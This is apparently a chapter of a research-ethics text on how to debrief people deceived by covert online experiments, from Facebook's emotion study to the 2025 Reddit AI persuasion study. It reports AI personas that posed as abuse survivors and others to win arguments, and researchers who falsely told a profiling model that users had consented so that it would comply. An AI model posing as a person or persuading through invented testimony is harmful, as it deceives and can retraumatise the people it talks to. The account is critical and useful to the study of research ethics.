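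It is hard to know how often companies have stopped publishing their experiments, because those that stop leave little evidence. In the "Emotional Contagion" section of *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik reports an argument that companies still run these experiments but no longer talk about them. Facebook's research rules, announced in October 2014, required more extensive review for collaborations with academics, and Meyer (2014) could not see why. This rule puts the extra burden on the projects most likely to be published.

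Companies have an incentive to hide experiments partly because disclosure depends on publication. Facebook got into trouble because it published, and a company that ran the same test and kept quiet would have had none. If companies had to inform participants whether or not they published, they would gain less by not publishing. But some companies would stop experimenting and apply untested policies to everyone, as the managers in Meyer's example illustrate.

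### How the public reacted

Hallinan and colleagues analysed 2,790 comments on 20 news articles about the study. Some commenters were shocked that Facebook experimented on users at all, and others feared its power to manipulate them. A third group thought everyone should already have expected this of Facebook and scolded those who hadn't, while a fourth saw nothing wrong. People who comment on news sites aren't a representative sample, and these commenters had already read headlines saying that Facebook had manipulated people. Still, their expectations differed so much that it is hard to accept London's view that Facebook stayed within what users could reasonably expect. Some hadn't known that Facebook filtered the News Feed.

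Many of the fears were out of proportion to the effects. Commenters worried about suicides and swung elections, whereas the experiment had changed about one word in a thousand. A direct message might have calmed some of them, especially if it told people which group they had been in and how small the average effect was. Facebook could have reassured most users that they had not been in the study.

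Commenters also raised a harm that the researchers had not measured. If Facebook hid someone's important news from a friend, the friend might not reply, and the relationship could suffer. The person who posted the news was not one of the experiment's targets and would have had even less reason to suspect an experiment. A follow-up email could also have helped with this, because someone who found a friend's missing post could at least have explained why they hadn't replied.

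### OkCupid's corrected scores and Koko's announcement

MediaPost reports that in July 2014 the dating site OkCupid admitted deliberately giving users false compatibility scores to test its matching algorithm. It had briefly told some pairs that they were good matches when the algorithm predicted otherwise, and it reportedly sent them their true scores afterwards. The Laboratorium (2014) lists sources on the Facebook and OkCupid controversies, including a Forbes article from the following day titled *How OkCupid Informed Users They'd Been Part Of An Experiment*.

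A corrected score tells the person who was misled which statement was false, so they can take the correction into account when deciding whether to arrange another date. But if the company doesn't explain that it gave the wrong score on purpose, users might think it had fixed a software error. They wouldn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't object to it or ask for their data back.

Koko, an online service where people give one another emotional support, disclosed its use of AI more publicly. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3 to help support about 4,000 people. The model drafted replies, which human helpers could review before sending. Morris reported that people rated these messages higher than ones humans wrote alone, but that the support stopped working once they learned a machine had helped write them.

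Many readers understood this to mean that Koko had kept the AI secret from people in distress. Morris answered that everyone had known about the feature while it was live. A public announcement is a poor way to settle such a question. Recipients who did not remember any notice could not tell from Morris's posts whether a particular comforting message had come from a person or GPT-3. A note attached to each message would have made that clear. Recipients also learned from the announcement that such messages had come to seem empty to others, which could upset someone who had found one helpful.

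### How far a filtered feed resembles an invented person

Grimmelmann wrote that Facebook's users were told, "seemingly by their friends", that the world was either cheerless or a paradise. Meyer replied, in effect, that any negative posts really came from the users' friends. Both descriptions are fair, because every post was genuine but the selection gave a misleading picture of how the friends' week had gone.

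An AI persona deceives people more thoroughly than Facebook's study did. Facebook's users may have believed for a week that their friends were gloomier than they were, but the friends were real and the missing posts were still on the friends' own pages. The tenants believe in a person who does not exist. They answer his questions, sympathise with him and perhaps follow his advice, and switching him off corrects none of this. OkCupid's false scores are more like the persona, because the site told users something untrue, but a single number is much easier to correct than six weeks of conversation. Koko's helpers were real people, even when a machine had drafted their words.

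A tenants' forum does not routinely supply its members with invented neighbours, and may expressly ban them, so the defence that Facebook filters feeds all the time also fails for personas. But both kinds of study change people's social surroundings without asking them, to see how they react. If that called for a debriefing after a week of missing posts, as Meyer thought, the case is stronger after six weeks of contact with a persona like "Bob".

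### What publication can disclose

At least one review board has accepted publication as a way of informing subjects. Walsh (2019), in *Experiments in Social Media*, describes an experiment in which Facebook showed some users messages encouraging them to vote in the 2010 US midterm elections. James Fowler of the University of California, San Diego, obtained a consent waiver from the university's board after promising that subjects would be informed through scientific journals, Facebook's blog and the media. The study drew wide attention, including coverage by 85 news outlets. Walsh nevertheless argues that researchers may need to contact subjects directly, especially after a waiver, and suggests that Facebook could have emailed everyone a summary after the election.

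Disclosure by publication suited that experiment better than most. The experiment included all 61 million adults in the United States who used Facebook on election day, so readers who remembered logging in could work out that they had taken part. Facebook had about 845 million monthly users when the emotion study began, and the study included roughly one in 1,200 of them. The odds were higher for people who used the site in English, but participants were still vastly outnumbered by non-participants who had the same reason to wonder whether they had been included.

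Publishing the emotion paper made Facebook answerable to the public. Without it, Grimmelmann and Henry couldn't have complained about the experiment, and many users might have gone on thinking that their feeds were unfiltered. But participants got no more from the paper than anyone else did. They couldn't find out what Facebook had hidden from them or withdraw their data, and those who missed the news didn't learn about the experiment at all.

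The forum team would face the same problem. Suppose its paper comes out 18 months after the study, and 40 of the 400 members who replied to a persona hear of it. If the paper mentions only "a large advice forum", those 40 can't tell whether it was theirs. If it names the forum but not the personas, the 40 may suspect every regular they talked to. Naming the personas would tell them which accounts were fake, but it would also expose their conversations with "Bob". In every case, the other 360 members still think Bob is a tenant, and anyone who withheld rent on his advice did so long before the paper appeared.

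## The Reddit persuasion experiment and disclosure through moderators

Researchers can inform a forum's members without waiting for a journal to publish the study if the moderators agree to tell them. In April 2025, moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum with almost four million subscribers, told members that AI personas had been arguing with them for months. The experiment measured persuasion rather than detection, but the researchers also wrote that nobody had raised the possibility of AI. Of all the precedents, this one most resembles the tenants' forum.

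### What the researchers did

Members of r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich used these deltas to compare AI-written arguments with human ones. Neither the team nor the university has published the researchers' names, but they described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

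Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the rest at random to three conditions.

| Condition | What the AI had to work with | Comments that earned a delta (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post's title and text | 17% (12% to 23%) |
| Personalization | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from their last 100 posts and comments | 18% (13% to 25%) |
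| Community Aligned | The post, with a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas | 9% (5% to 14%) |
| Human members, for comparison | | 3% (2% to 3%) |

For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and a language model chose between them in a knockout tournament. One of the team's accounts posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes. The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless.

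The persuasion rates are less reliable than they look. The team commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478, or 45%. If people who hadn't been persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's rates are too high. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. That is still more than twice the human rate, and it may be too low, because Reddit hid some of the comments, so nobody could award them a delta.

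Personalization did only about one percentage point better than Generic, and their intervals overlap almost completely. The researchers guessed people's ethnicity and politics without asking them, but this did not clearly improve persuasion.

### How often the AI claimed an identity

Many of the comments relied on invented identities or experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes a persona that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and one that criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man". Another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder reports another that opposed a ban on paid surrogacy by claiming to have been a surrogate mother.

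In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed 1,532 archived comments from the experiment. The AI claimed a social, professional or personal identity in 657 of them (42.9%) and referred to the identity of the person or group it was arguing about in 707 (46.1%). It did at least one of these in 1,030 (67.2%). A language model coded the comments, and the researchers checked only 100 of its identity labels and found no systematic errors. The percentages may therefore be somewhat off, but a rate near 43% is far too high for the invented identities to have been slips that a human reviewer missed.

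The Decoder suggests that the false identities belonged to the Personalization condition. But if the three conditions were about the same size, Personalization would account for only about 511 of the archived comments, and at least 146 of the identity claims would have come from the other two conditions.

A debriefing would therefore have had to correct the invented stories as well as the belief that a person had written the comments.

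### Counting the accounts, comments and people

The published counts of accounts differ, which would matter to anyone trying to list the people affected. The researchers told the forum that they had tried to launch 34 accounts and that Reddit had "shadow-banned" 21 within two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). A shadow-banned account can still post, but other users don't see its posts. That leaves 13 accounts, the number the moderators later listed. Jaidka and Ahmed mention 34 accounts in their text and 33 in their data, perhaps because one left nothing in the archive.

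The Decoder's count of 1,783 comments is consistent with the "more than 1,700" in other reports. The archive is smaller, presumably because some comments had disappeared before anyone compiled it. The abstract's figure of 1,061 is a count of posts, and the researchers wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running. The count may also exclude posts where Reddit had hidden the AI's reply.

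None of these figures is a count of people. The archived comments appeared in 1,515 threads, so at most 1,515 posters received a reply from a persona, and fewer if some started several threads. Other members joined those discussions, and an unknown number read them. Jaidka and Ahmed's data list five Reddit forums, although their text describes only r/ChangeMyView. If the personas did comment on other forums, an announcement on r/ChangeMyView was not addressed to the people they encountered on those forums.

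### An ethics committee that could only advise

The University of Zurich's Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants "as much as possible", and comply fully with the platform's rules.

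The researchers did not have to follow this advice. The university says its committee's opinions are not legally binding, and the committee cannot reject a study. But the researchers wrote in their abstract that the committee had approved the experiment, and many readers would take that to mean the committee could have rejected it.

The advice about informing people was also vague. A team that thinks any warning would ruin its experiment can read "as much as possible" as permission to tell people afterwards, and the phrase doesn't specify whom to tell or how. The advice about rules was much clearer. r/ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI, so the researchers could have complied only by labelling their accounts or getting the moderators to make an exception.

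The committee also reviewed a different design from the one the researchers used. In *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) told the forum that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting it again. The researchers had cited a provision that lets teams apply for a group of studies before settling the details of each. As a result, the committee apparently never assessed the profiling of posters, the part that most needed outside scrutiny.

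The profiling involved another false statement. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the researchers' instructions to the model that guessed posters' traits. The instructions said that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers declined to answer 404 Media's questions, but the most likely reason for the false statement is that they feared the model would otherwise refuse.

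#### Who was responsible

The university later denied that the experiment was its own. It told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, and that no Zurich researchers or students were working on it at the time. But the researchers cited the committee's approval number when they contacted the moderators. The university also handled the moderators' complaint and gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The warning is hard to explain if the principal investigator was the lead researcher who had left, but they may have been different people. Zurich's data protection commissioner said she didn't know whether the university or individual researchers had run the experiment.

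Cornell did not review Facebook's emotion study because it treated the data collection as the company's responsibility. Zurich reviewed the Reddit experiment but later disclaimed it because the lead researcher had changed jobs. In both cases, no institution accepted the task of informing participants. When an ethics committee gives its opinion, it can guard against this by recording who will debrief participants if the lead researcher leaves.

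### From the first message to the apology

While the personas were still active, the researchers wrote in their abstract that they would "appropriately disclose" the experiment to the community when it ended. The disclosure then went as follows:

- **17 March 2025.** The researchers wrote to the moderators as part of what they called a disclosure step. They admitted breaking the rule against AI comments and apologised for that, but said the topic was important enough to justify it. They supplied a draft of the results and a list of accounts, and asked to "debrief" the forum.
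- **Late March and April.** The moderators complained to the university. Among other things, they wanted a public apology, an internal review and no publication. The university replied that it had investigated and issued a warning, that it could not forbid publication, and that the risks had been minimal.
- **26 April.** The moderators told the members in a public post. They named the 13 accounts that were still active and gave addresses for questions to the researchers, the university and themselves. They locked the personas' comments to stop new replies, but left them readable so that members could see them in context.
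- **28 April.** Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, condemned the experiment, said Reddit had banned the accounts, and announced "formal legal demands". Reddit also removed the AI-written comments. It later authorised the moderators to release the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed used.
- **29 April.** The university said that the researchers had decided not to publish.
- **Soon afterwards.** The researchers offered what they called a "full and deeply felt apology". They also said they had permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports.

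The researchers' apology of 17 March is the kind that Um objects to, because they apologized for breaking the rule while maintaining that they had been right to break it. In their later apology, they went further, but expressed regret mainly for the discomfort people had felt.

Leaving the comments up let members find the exact words that had persuaded or upset them, but it also let newcomers read false testimony. Removing the comments hid that testimony but kept members from looking up what they had read. An archive that clearly labels every comment as AI-written avoids both problems, and it would have been better to have one ready before Reddit deleted anything.

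### Whether anyone contacted the people who had replied

Nobody seems to have individually contacted the users who interacted with the bots. A few days after the apology, Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Community Signal, a podcast for people who run online communities, that it was still an open question whether all of those users could be notified. He also wanted to know whether the data would be fully deleted. The university doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its internal investigation.

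The posters would have been easy to reach. The researchers knew which threads they had commented in, and the usernames were public. At 100 messages a day, the researchers could have written to all 1,515 posters in about two weeks. Reddit might have blocked so many messages from an unfamiliar account, but the company could have sent them itself.

The team could also have messaged each poster to say whether its software had guessed their ethnicity and politics before replying, which no announcement disclosed. The software profiled posters in the Personalization condition, probably about a third of the total, but the archive does not show which condition a comment belonged to. Posters who find their thread there can learn that a persona replied to them, but not whether they were profiled.

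In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst argues that researchers who study people without consent must inform them as soon as possible, explain why they did it, and let them opt out of having their data used. The message that the moderators quoted contained an explanation but no way to opt out. The team gave up the dataset only after a public outcry. This had roughly the same effect as everyone opting out, but participants have only the team's word that it happened.

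### Moderators as messengers

The moderators did some things that strangers could not have done. They checked the researchers' list against the forum and confirmed that the accounts were what the researchers said. They could address bystanders as well as the people who had replied. When a member asked about the accounts Reddit had already closed, MacGregor listed those too, so that members had less reason to suspect everyone else. He called the researchers "extremely forthcoming" in supplying this information.

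But the moderators' announcement was also a complaint, so members first read the researchers' reasons in a post that rejected them. This is understandable, since the moderators had just learned that they had been deceived too. The researchers defended themselves for a while through an account that the moderators had vetted, and then referred journalists to the university. By then they were in danger. One of them told another Zurich scholar about dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), and MacGregor removed a threat from the announcement thread. The moderators decided to protect the researchers' identities, although many members objected. Members with questions therefore had to ask someone anonymous, whereas Milkman and Akinola had signed their email to the professors.

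The members learned of the experiment 40 days after the moderators did. The moderators decide by consensus and took about a week to agree on their complaint. They then waited for the university's reply, and some members later asked why they hadn't been told sooner. A research team that relies on moderators to pass on the news can't control when people receive it. It also gives unpaid volunteers a lot of work, which in this case included dealing with hostile messages.

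The researchers could have avoided most of this by approaching the moderators before the experiment. Hurst compares a forum to a school, where researchers need the administration's permission before they study anyone. The moderators say they would have refused, which may be why the researchers did not ask, but a likely refusal is a poor excuse. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one moderator said that they are happy to help researchers who come to them first, and pointed to earlier studies in which the forum had taken part.

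Although moderators can refuse an experiment on behalf of the whole forum, they can't consent to it for a member who is about to describe her own assault to a persona posing as a survivor. Even if the moderators had agreed, the researchers would still have owed an explanation to each person who exchanged messages with a persona.

### The claim that nobody noticed

The researchers wrote in their abstract that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. They took this to confirm that people find AI-written text hard to recognise, and to hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities.

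MacGregor's experience contradicts this reading. He was an ordinary member for part of the experiment and became interested in an account active in some of the same discussions as him. He first thought it was part of a foreign government's misinformation campaign, but its comments made no sense as propaganda. He identified it as a bot but did not report it. After he became a moderator, he learned that the account was the researchers' and felt guilty for having done nothing.

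His story doesn't show how many members noticed. He recalled his suspicion after learning the truth, which may have made it seem firmer than it had been. He may also have thought that the account was automated without thinking that a language model wrote its arguments. But his case shows that a member could notice and say nothing, so the researchers could not infer from silence that members had been fooled.

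Members also had reasons not to speak up in the threads. In their announcement, the moderators had to explain that the forum's Rule 3 did not bar people from discussing the fake accounts there, which suggests members thought the rule ordinarily barred such discussion. Members could report an account privately instead, but the researchers would not have seen the report. The moderators were so far behind with reports that they had recruited MacGregor to help.

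A small calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose that 76 of the 1,515 posters, or 5%, suspected an AI, and that each of them had a 2% chance of saying so in the thread. The chance that none of them did is

0.98^76 = 0.22

or more than one in five. If the chance of speaking up were 1%, it would be nearly one in two. Both percentages are invented, but the researchers had no evidence to rule them out.

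Reddit's own systems detected far more, shadow-banning 62% of the accounts within two weeks. A spokesperson told Research Live that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment. The systems may have relied on signs that readers can't see, such as how an account was created or operated, so this doesn't show that members could recognise the AI from its writing. It does mean that the 13 remaining accounts had got past a filter, and that the 34 accounts as a whole did not blend in.

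The researchers could have tested their claim during debriefing by writing to each poster and asking, before identifying the AI account, whether any replies in the thread had seemed to come from an AI. Answers about the human replies would have provided a false-alarm rate. Once the moderators had published the account names, it was too late to ask, because posters could already find out which replies came from an AI.

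### The defence and the objections

The researchers gave the usual reason for covert work, that a warning would have changed how people behaved. Members of r/ChangeMyView had also asked for arguments against their views. The 13 accounts together made about 10 to 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily posts, so the team considered its presence negligible. The university added that the findings were important and the risks minimal, and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate.

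The share of posts is a poor measure of harm. It reflects how rarely an average reader would have come across a persona, but a poster who received a reply from an invented abuse survivor was fully exposed to one. Hurst thinks that participants could have been humiliated or that a comment could have reawakened a trauma, and that the persona of a trauma therapist probably meant the study did not qualify as low-risk. She concedes that she might not have foreseen that persona if she had reviewed the plan, but the researchers didn't need to foresee it because they read the comments.

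Casey Fiesler, one of the scholars who analysed news comments about Facebook's study, rejected the low-risk label too, citing members' reactions as evidence of harm. Before any ordinary member knew about the experiment, the university had told the moderators that the risks were minimal, so its assessment could not take those reactions into account.

Critics also doubted that the experiment was necessary. The philosopher Christian Tarsney told The Atlantic that laboratory experiments had already found AI to be more persuasive than most people. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, without posting anything. Neither method shows how people respond when they suspect nothing, so the researchers had a gap to fill. Whether filling it justified this experiment is again a question of practicability, and the committee had told the researchers that their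 justification needed more work.

Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, saw a problem beyond deception, telling Swissinfo that the researchers had wilfully broken the rules on which a community builds its trust. That objection would apply even if every comment had been accurate and kind.

### Harm to the forum

r/ChangeMyView works only if members believe that the people arguing with them mean what they write. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. MacGregor argued that research ethics concentrates too much on harm to individuals. The researchers had considered whether a given comment might traumatise someone, he said, but had not thought enough about the community until it complained.

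Nobody seems to have measured trust on the forum before and after the announcement. The evidence is about 1,500 comments under the announcement, many of them angry, and people who comment on such a post are probably angrier than those who don't. One reader of Retraction Watch objected that the members' trust had been misplaced all along. The objection has some merit, since the moderators were already removing other people's bots every day. But members knew about that threat and had moderators working against it, while the researchers added to it and took up the volunteer moderators' time.

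The experiment also damaged trust in researchers. MacGregor thought it tragic that the people best equipped to help forums deal with AI were now distrusted. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research warned that companies use such scandals to justify restricting outside research while continuing to experiment on their own users. It also counted the groups the personas impersonated among those wronged. A Black reader who never took part in the thread may object to a research team using AI to speak as a Black man, but would not appear on any list of participants.

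The moderators wanted the results suppressed so that other researchers would not feel free to experiment on the forum. They succeeded in preventing a journal article, though copies of the abstract still circulate. The researchers had justified deceiving people by the value of the findings, but without a full paper, the public got only part of that benefit, and outsiders can't properly check how the researchers handled the 583 discarded posts.

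### What a better debriefing could have repaired

With a better debriefing, the researchers could have told each poster which account was a persona, which parts of its story were invented, and whether the software had profiled them. They could have deleted the guessed traits at once and offered withdrawal before anyone demanded it. They could also have learned who had suspected an AI. They could have done all this on 17 March, with little downside beyond some hostile replies.

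Some of the damage to trust was also repairable. The full list of accounts helped. An announcement agreed with the moderators in advance would probably have caused less anger than one made after weeks of dispute, but it would still have caused a lot because the forum bans undisclosed AI.

A debriefing could not have made up for the researchers' failure to ask the moderators for permission or to get a review of the design they actually used. Nor could it have made the false statement about consent in the profiling instructions true. An explanation in April could not undo a February conversation between someone who had been abused and a persona that falsely claimed to have been. To prevent such conversations, the researchers needed to forbid those personas.

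The tenants' forum team should therefore ask the moderators for permission before it creates any personas, and accept a refusal. If the moderators agree, they and the team can settle the wording of the public notice and who will answer questions. But the team also wants to see how moderators respond to suspicions, and it can't learn this from moderators who know about the personas. The team could ask all the moderators for permission to run a study at some point in the next year, and give the dates and account names to only one, who would stay out of any decisions about those accounts and could stop the study.

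Even if both sides had agreed on a notice, the 400 members who replied to a persona would still have needed private messages, because many of them would never have seen the notice.

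## Choosing when to disclose

Suppose the moderators have agreed to a notice, and the team has a private message ready for each of the 400 members who replied to a persona. The team could send each message right after that member's last exchange, or wait until it finishes collecting data, finishes its analysis or publishes its paper. Members have an interest in hearing early, while the team wants to keep the personas hidden as long as they are posting. The personas stop posting after day 42, so the team needs another reason to wait longer.

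### What the psychologists' code requires

The best-known rule on timing is Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, which covers deception. Psychologists must explain any deception to participants as early as is feasible, preferably when the person's participation ends but "no later than at the conclusion of the data collection", and let them withdraw their data. The standard allows deception only if the study has significant prospective value and no effective method without deception is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

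Standard 8.08, which covers debriefing in general, requires psychologists to promptly offer participants information about the nature, results and conclusions of the research, and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants may have. If scientific or humane values justify delaying or withholding this information, psychologists must take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. If they learn that their procedures have harmed someone, they must take reasonable steps to minimise the harm.

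Standards 8.07 and 8.08 are more naturally read as letting a team delay its results but not its explanation of the deception. 8.07 requires that explanation by the end of data collection, without exception, and a team seldom has results by then. A team might argue instead that the "nature" of its research includes the deception, so that 8.08 lets it delay the whole explanation until publication. Even a team with a good reason for delay has to reduce the risk of harm in the meantime. On the tenants' forum, that would at least mean correcting any wrong legal claim at once and continuing to read members' replies to the personas.

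The code binds psychologists, but universities have extended similar rules to other researchers. Radford University applies the code's time limit to all researchers and asks them to state in the protocol who will debrief participants, when and how. Under Brandeis University's *Deception in Research*, investigators should debrief each person immediately. If that would damage the research, they can wait until all the subjects have finished, but they must justify the delay to the review board. Northwestern University's *Guidance for Research Involving Deception or Incomplete Disclosure* (2023) allows a delay in rare cases, such as when early participants might tell later ones about the study.

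The American Psychological Association is revising its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct*. The December 2024 draft (2024) would change the deadline for explaining deception to "no later than immediately after data collection". It would also require the research protocol to justify any delay in debriefing, which would make it harder for a team to come up with a reason afterwards. The draft is weaker in one respect, because it would only require psychologists to correct misconceptions that participants *express*, and a tenant who believes "Bob's" story about his landlord may never mention it. The association's *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme for its August 2026 convention, still listed a session on the current draft, so the revision was unfinished then.

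### How long members wait

To compare the four moments, this section uses an example in which all the figures are invented. Each of the 400 members has one exchange with a persona, and these exchanges are spread evenly over the 42 days. The analysis takes a year, the paper comes out 18 months after the study, and 2% of members abandon their accounts each month.

| When the team tells people | Average wait after the exchange | Members it can still reach | Could telling people spoil the data? |
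|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after each exchange | Less than a day | 400 | Yes |
| On day 42, when data collection ends | 21 days | About 394 | No |
| After a year of analysis | 386 days | About 310 | No |
| At publication | About 569 days | About 274 | No |

Individual waits vary widely around these averages. If the team tells everyone on day 42, a member who replied on the first day waits almost six weeks, and one who replied on the last evening waits a few hours. Members who keep talking to "Bob" will wait less time after their last exchange, but they will have believed he was a person for longer.

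Telling people straight away is the kindest option on these figures, but it is hard to do on a public forum. While the persona is still posting, the team can't know whether a member has finished talking to it. The team could treat a week without a reply as the end, but the member would then learn that "Bob" is a program while it is still giving advice to everyone else.

### The risk of a leak

Someone who learns about the study early may tell the rest of the forum. If each person has a 1% chance of exposing the study publicly, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of the first 100 does so is

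1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

or about 63%. At roughly 9.5 exchanges a day, the team would have told 100 people by day 11. The chance of exposure would pass one half after 69 people, about a week into the study.

The 1% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.1% per person, the chance of exposure is about 10% for the first 100 people and 33% for all 400. But the true figure on a forum could easily be higher than 1%, because an angry member can simply start a thread where the personas are posting. Members who had not yet been told would then find out from that thread, so a leak would hurt participants as well as the data.

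This is a fairly strong reason to wait until day 42, but not to wait longer, because once the team has its data, a leak can't change how members behaved.

The team can explain the deception now and send the full results later, which Standards 8.07 and 8.08 together also seem to require. The best remaining reason for delay is that the team could tell people something more useful after its analysis, such as how few members had recognised the personas, but a rough count of the survey answers takes only an afternoon.

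Waiting also makes withdrawal harder. The team would have to keep the file that links usernames to data for another year and redo its analysis if anyone withdrew. If someone withdraws after publication, the team can delete that person's records, but the published results will still reflect their data.

### Shorter studies and separate groups

A team can reduce the wait by running a shorter study. If the forum study ran for 14 days instead of 42, the average wait would fall from 21 days to seven, but at the same rate of replies, only about 133 members would take part. If they answered the survey as the 400 did, the 95% confidence interval for d′, the measure of how well people tell AIs from humans, would widen from roughly −0.04 to 0.34 to roughly −0.18 to 0.48. The team would also learn less about whether members become suspicious of a persona they have known for weeks.

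The team could recover the lost precision by running ten personas on each of three tenants' forums for the same 14 days. This would again reach about 400 people, with an average wait of seven days, and nobody would hear about the study until the runs on all three forums had finished. But the team would disturb three communities and need permission from three sets of moderators.

Running the three forums one after another has a different advantage. The team would see how the first group took the news before deceiving the second, and could cancel the remaining runs if many people were furious or hurt. But by then it would have told 133 people, and if each had a 1% chance of making the study public, the chance of public exposure would be 74%. The chance of the news reaching the other forums might be lower, but tenants who use one advice forum may well use another.

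Debriefing a small group first is a reasonable compromise. Telling 20 people carries an 18% risk on the same assumption, and their reactions could still expose a serious problem. Staggering the debriefing makes little sense on a single forum, where the first group can talk to the second.

### Jill Watson and the students who could guess

Georgia Tech has tried both disclosure at the end and partial disclosure at the start. In January 2016, the computer scientist Ashok Goel added an AI teaching assistant called "Jill Watson" to an online master's course on artificial intelligence. According to Georgia Tech's *Artificial Intelligence Course Creates AI Teaching Assistant* (2016), about 300 students posted some 10,000 messages a term, many of them asking the same routine questions. At first, human assistants checked Jill's answers before posting them. By the end of March, the system posted an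 answer by itself whenever it was at least 97% confident.

On 26 April, near the end of term, Goel told the students that Jill was an AI. *Jill Watson Doesn't Care if You're Pregnant* (Eicher, Polepeddi and Goel, 2017) explains that the university's review board had approved the deception and that telling students earlier would have biased how they perceived the assistant. The students reacted warmly. *Jill Watson's Terrific Twos* (Tate, 2018) reports that nobody complained and that one student wanted to nominate Jill for an outstanding-assistant award.

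This is encouraging, but tenants might react very differently. The students had chosen to study AI, and they asked Jill about things like word limits and deadlines, so they had told it little they might regret. Some may also have been reluctant to criticise an experiment by the professor who was about to grade them.

From the autumn of 2016, students knew more in advance. Georgia Tech's *Jill Watson, Round Three* (2017) quotes Goel as telling them at the start of term that some assistants "may or may not be computers". Two were AI agents: "Stacy Sisko", who welcomed students and posted weekly updates, and "Ian Braun", who answered routine questions. Twelve of the 13 human assistants also used pseudonyms, so that students couldn't identify the AIs by searching for the assistants' names online.

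In an end-of-term poll, slightly more than half the students correctly identified Stacy as an AI, but only 16% identified Ian. More than 10% mistook two of the human assistants for AIs, so Ian attracted only a little more suspicion than some real people, even though everyone knew to look for an AI. The pseudonyms also protected the human assistants, because students who mistook them for programs attached that guess to an invented name.

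Goel's warning may have changed how students behaved. Georgia Tech reported in January 2017 that Ian had answered fewer questions than expected, possibly because some students had phrased their questions in new ways to outsmart the computer. But *Jill Watson* (Goel and Polepeddi, 2018) reports that Ian answered a larger share of routine questions than Jill had, and answered more of them correctly. The later account probably rests on fuller data, so the 2017 report is weak evidence that the warning damaged the experiment.

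The later terms show that disclosure doesn't have to end a line of research. Each term, Eicher and colleagues gave the agents new names, identified the agents at the end, and started again with new students, most of whom knew about the practice when they enrolled. A tenants' forum can't replace its members every four months, but a team that used a panel of consenting tenants could tell each group at the end which of their correspondents were AI.

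When Eicher and colleagues adapted the technology for an introductory programming course open to the public, they decided against deception, and the new assistant, "Noelle King", told students it was a program. These students had more varied backgrounds, no declared interest in AI and little human support if something went wrong. Tenants asking for help with an eviction notice are much more like them than like Goel's students.

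### The order of the closing steps

At Georgia Tech, the instructors polled students about which assistants were AI before they joined the discussion and announced the answer, so the announcement couldn't influence anyone's guess. For the tenants' forum, the closing steps could run as follows:

1. **Day 42: stop the personas.** If "Bob" were still posting when the survey arrived, members would naturally ask him whether he was real.
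2. **Days 43 and 44: ask the detection questions.** The team sends the survey to all 400 members at once, says that it comes from university researchers, and promises everyone an explanation on day 45 whether or not they answer.
3. **Day 45: disclose.** The private messages and the moderators' notice go out within the same hour. On r/ChangeMyView, by contrast, members heard 40 days after the moderators did.
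4. **Straight after the explanation: offer withdrawal.** Members can't sensibly decide what should happen to their data until they know how the team obtained it. The offer comes in the same message and stays open for 30 days, and the team starts its main analysis when it closes.

With this timetable, the average wait rises from 21 days to 24. The team could instead put the explanation on the last screen of the survey, which would spare early respondents two days of wondering about their neighbours. But some of them would post the explanation before others had replied. I would accept the two-day delay, provided the team tells anyone who writes to ask.

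The survey is data collection, so the team could stretch the limit in 8.07 by keeping the survey open for months. To prevent this, the team should fix the closing date in its protocol. It also needs enough people available when the messages go out, because some members will be upset and many will have questions. Radford asks its review board to consider whether researchers have the skill and resources to deal with upset participants. A team that is about to leave for a conference would not meet that standard.

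### Events that should bring disclosure forward

Day 45 should be the deadline for disclosure, because some members will need to know sooner. Before it creates any personas, the team should list the events that trigger early disclosure. Someone has to read members' replies every day to notice these events. The moderator who knows about the study could decide doubtful cases, since the team has an interest in finishing it.

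| Event | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
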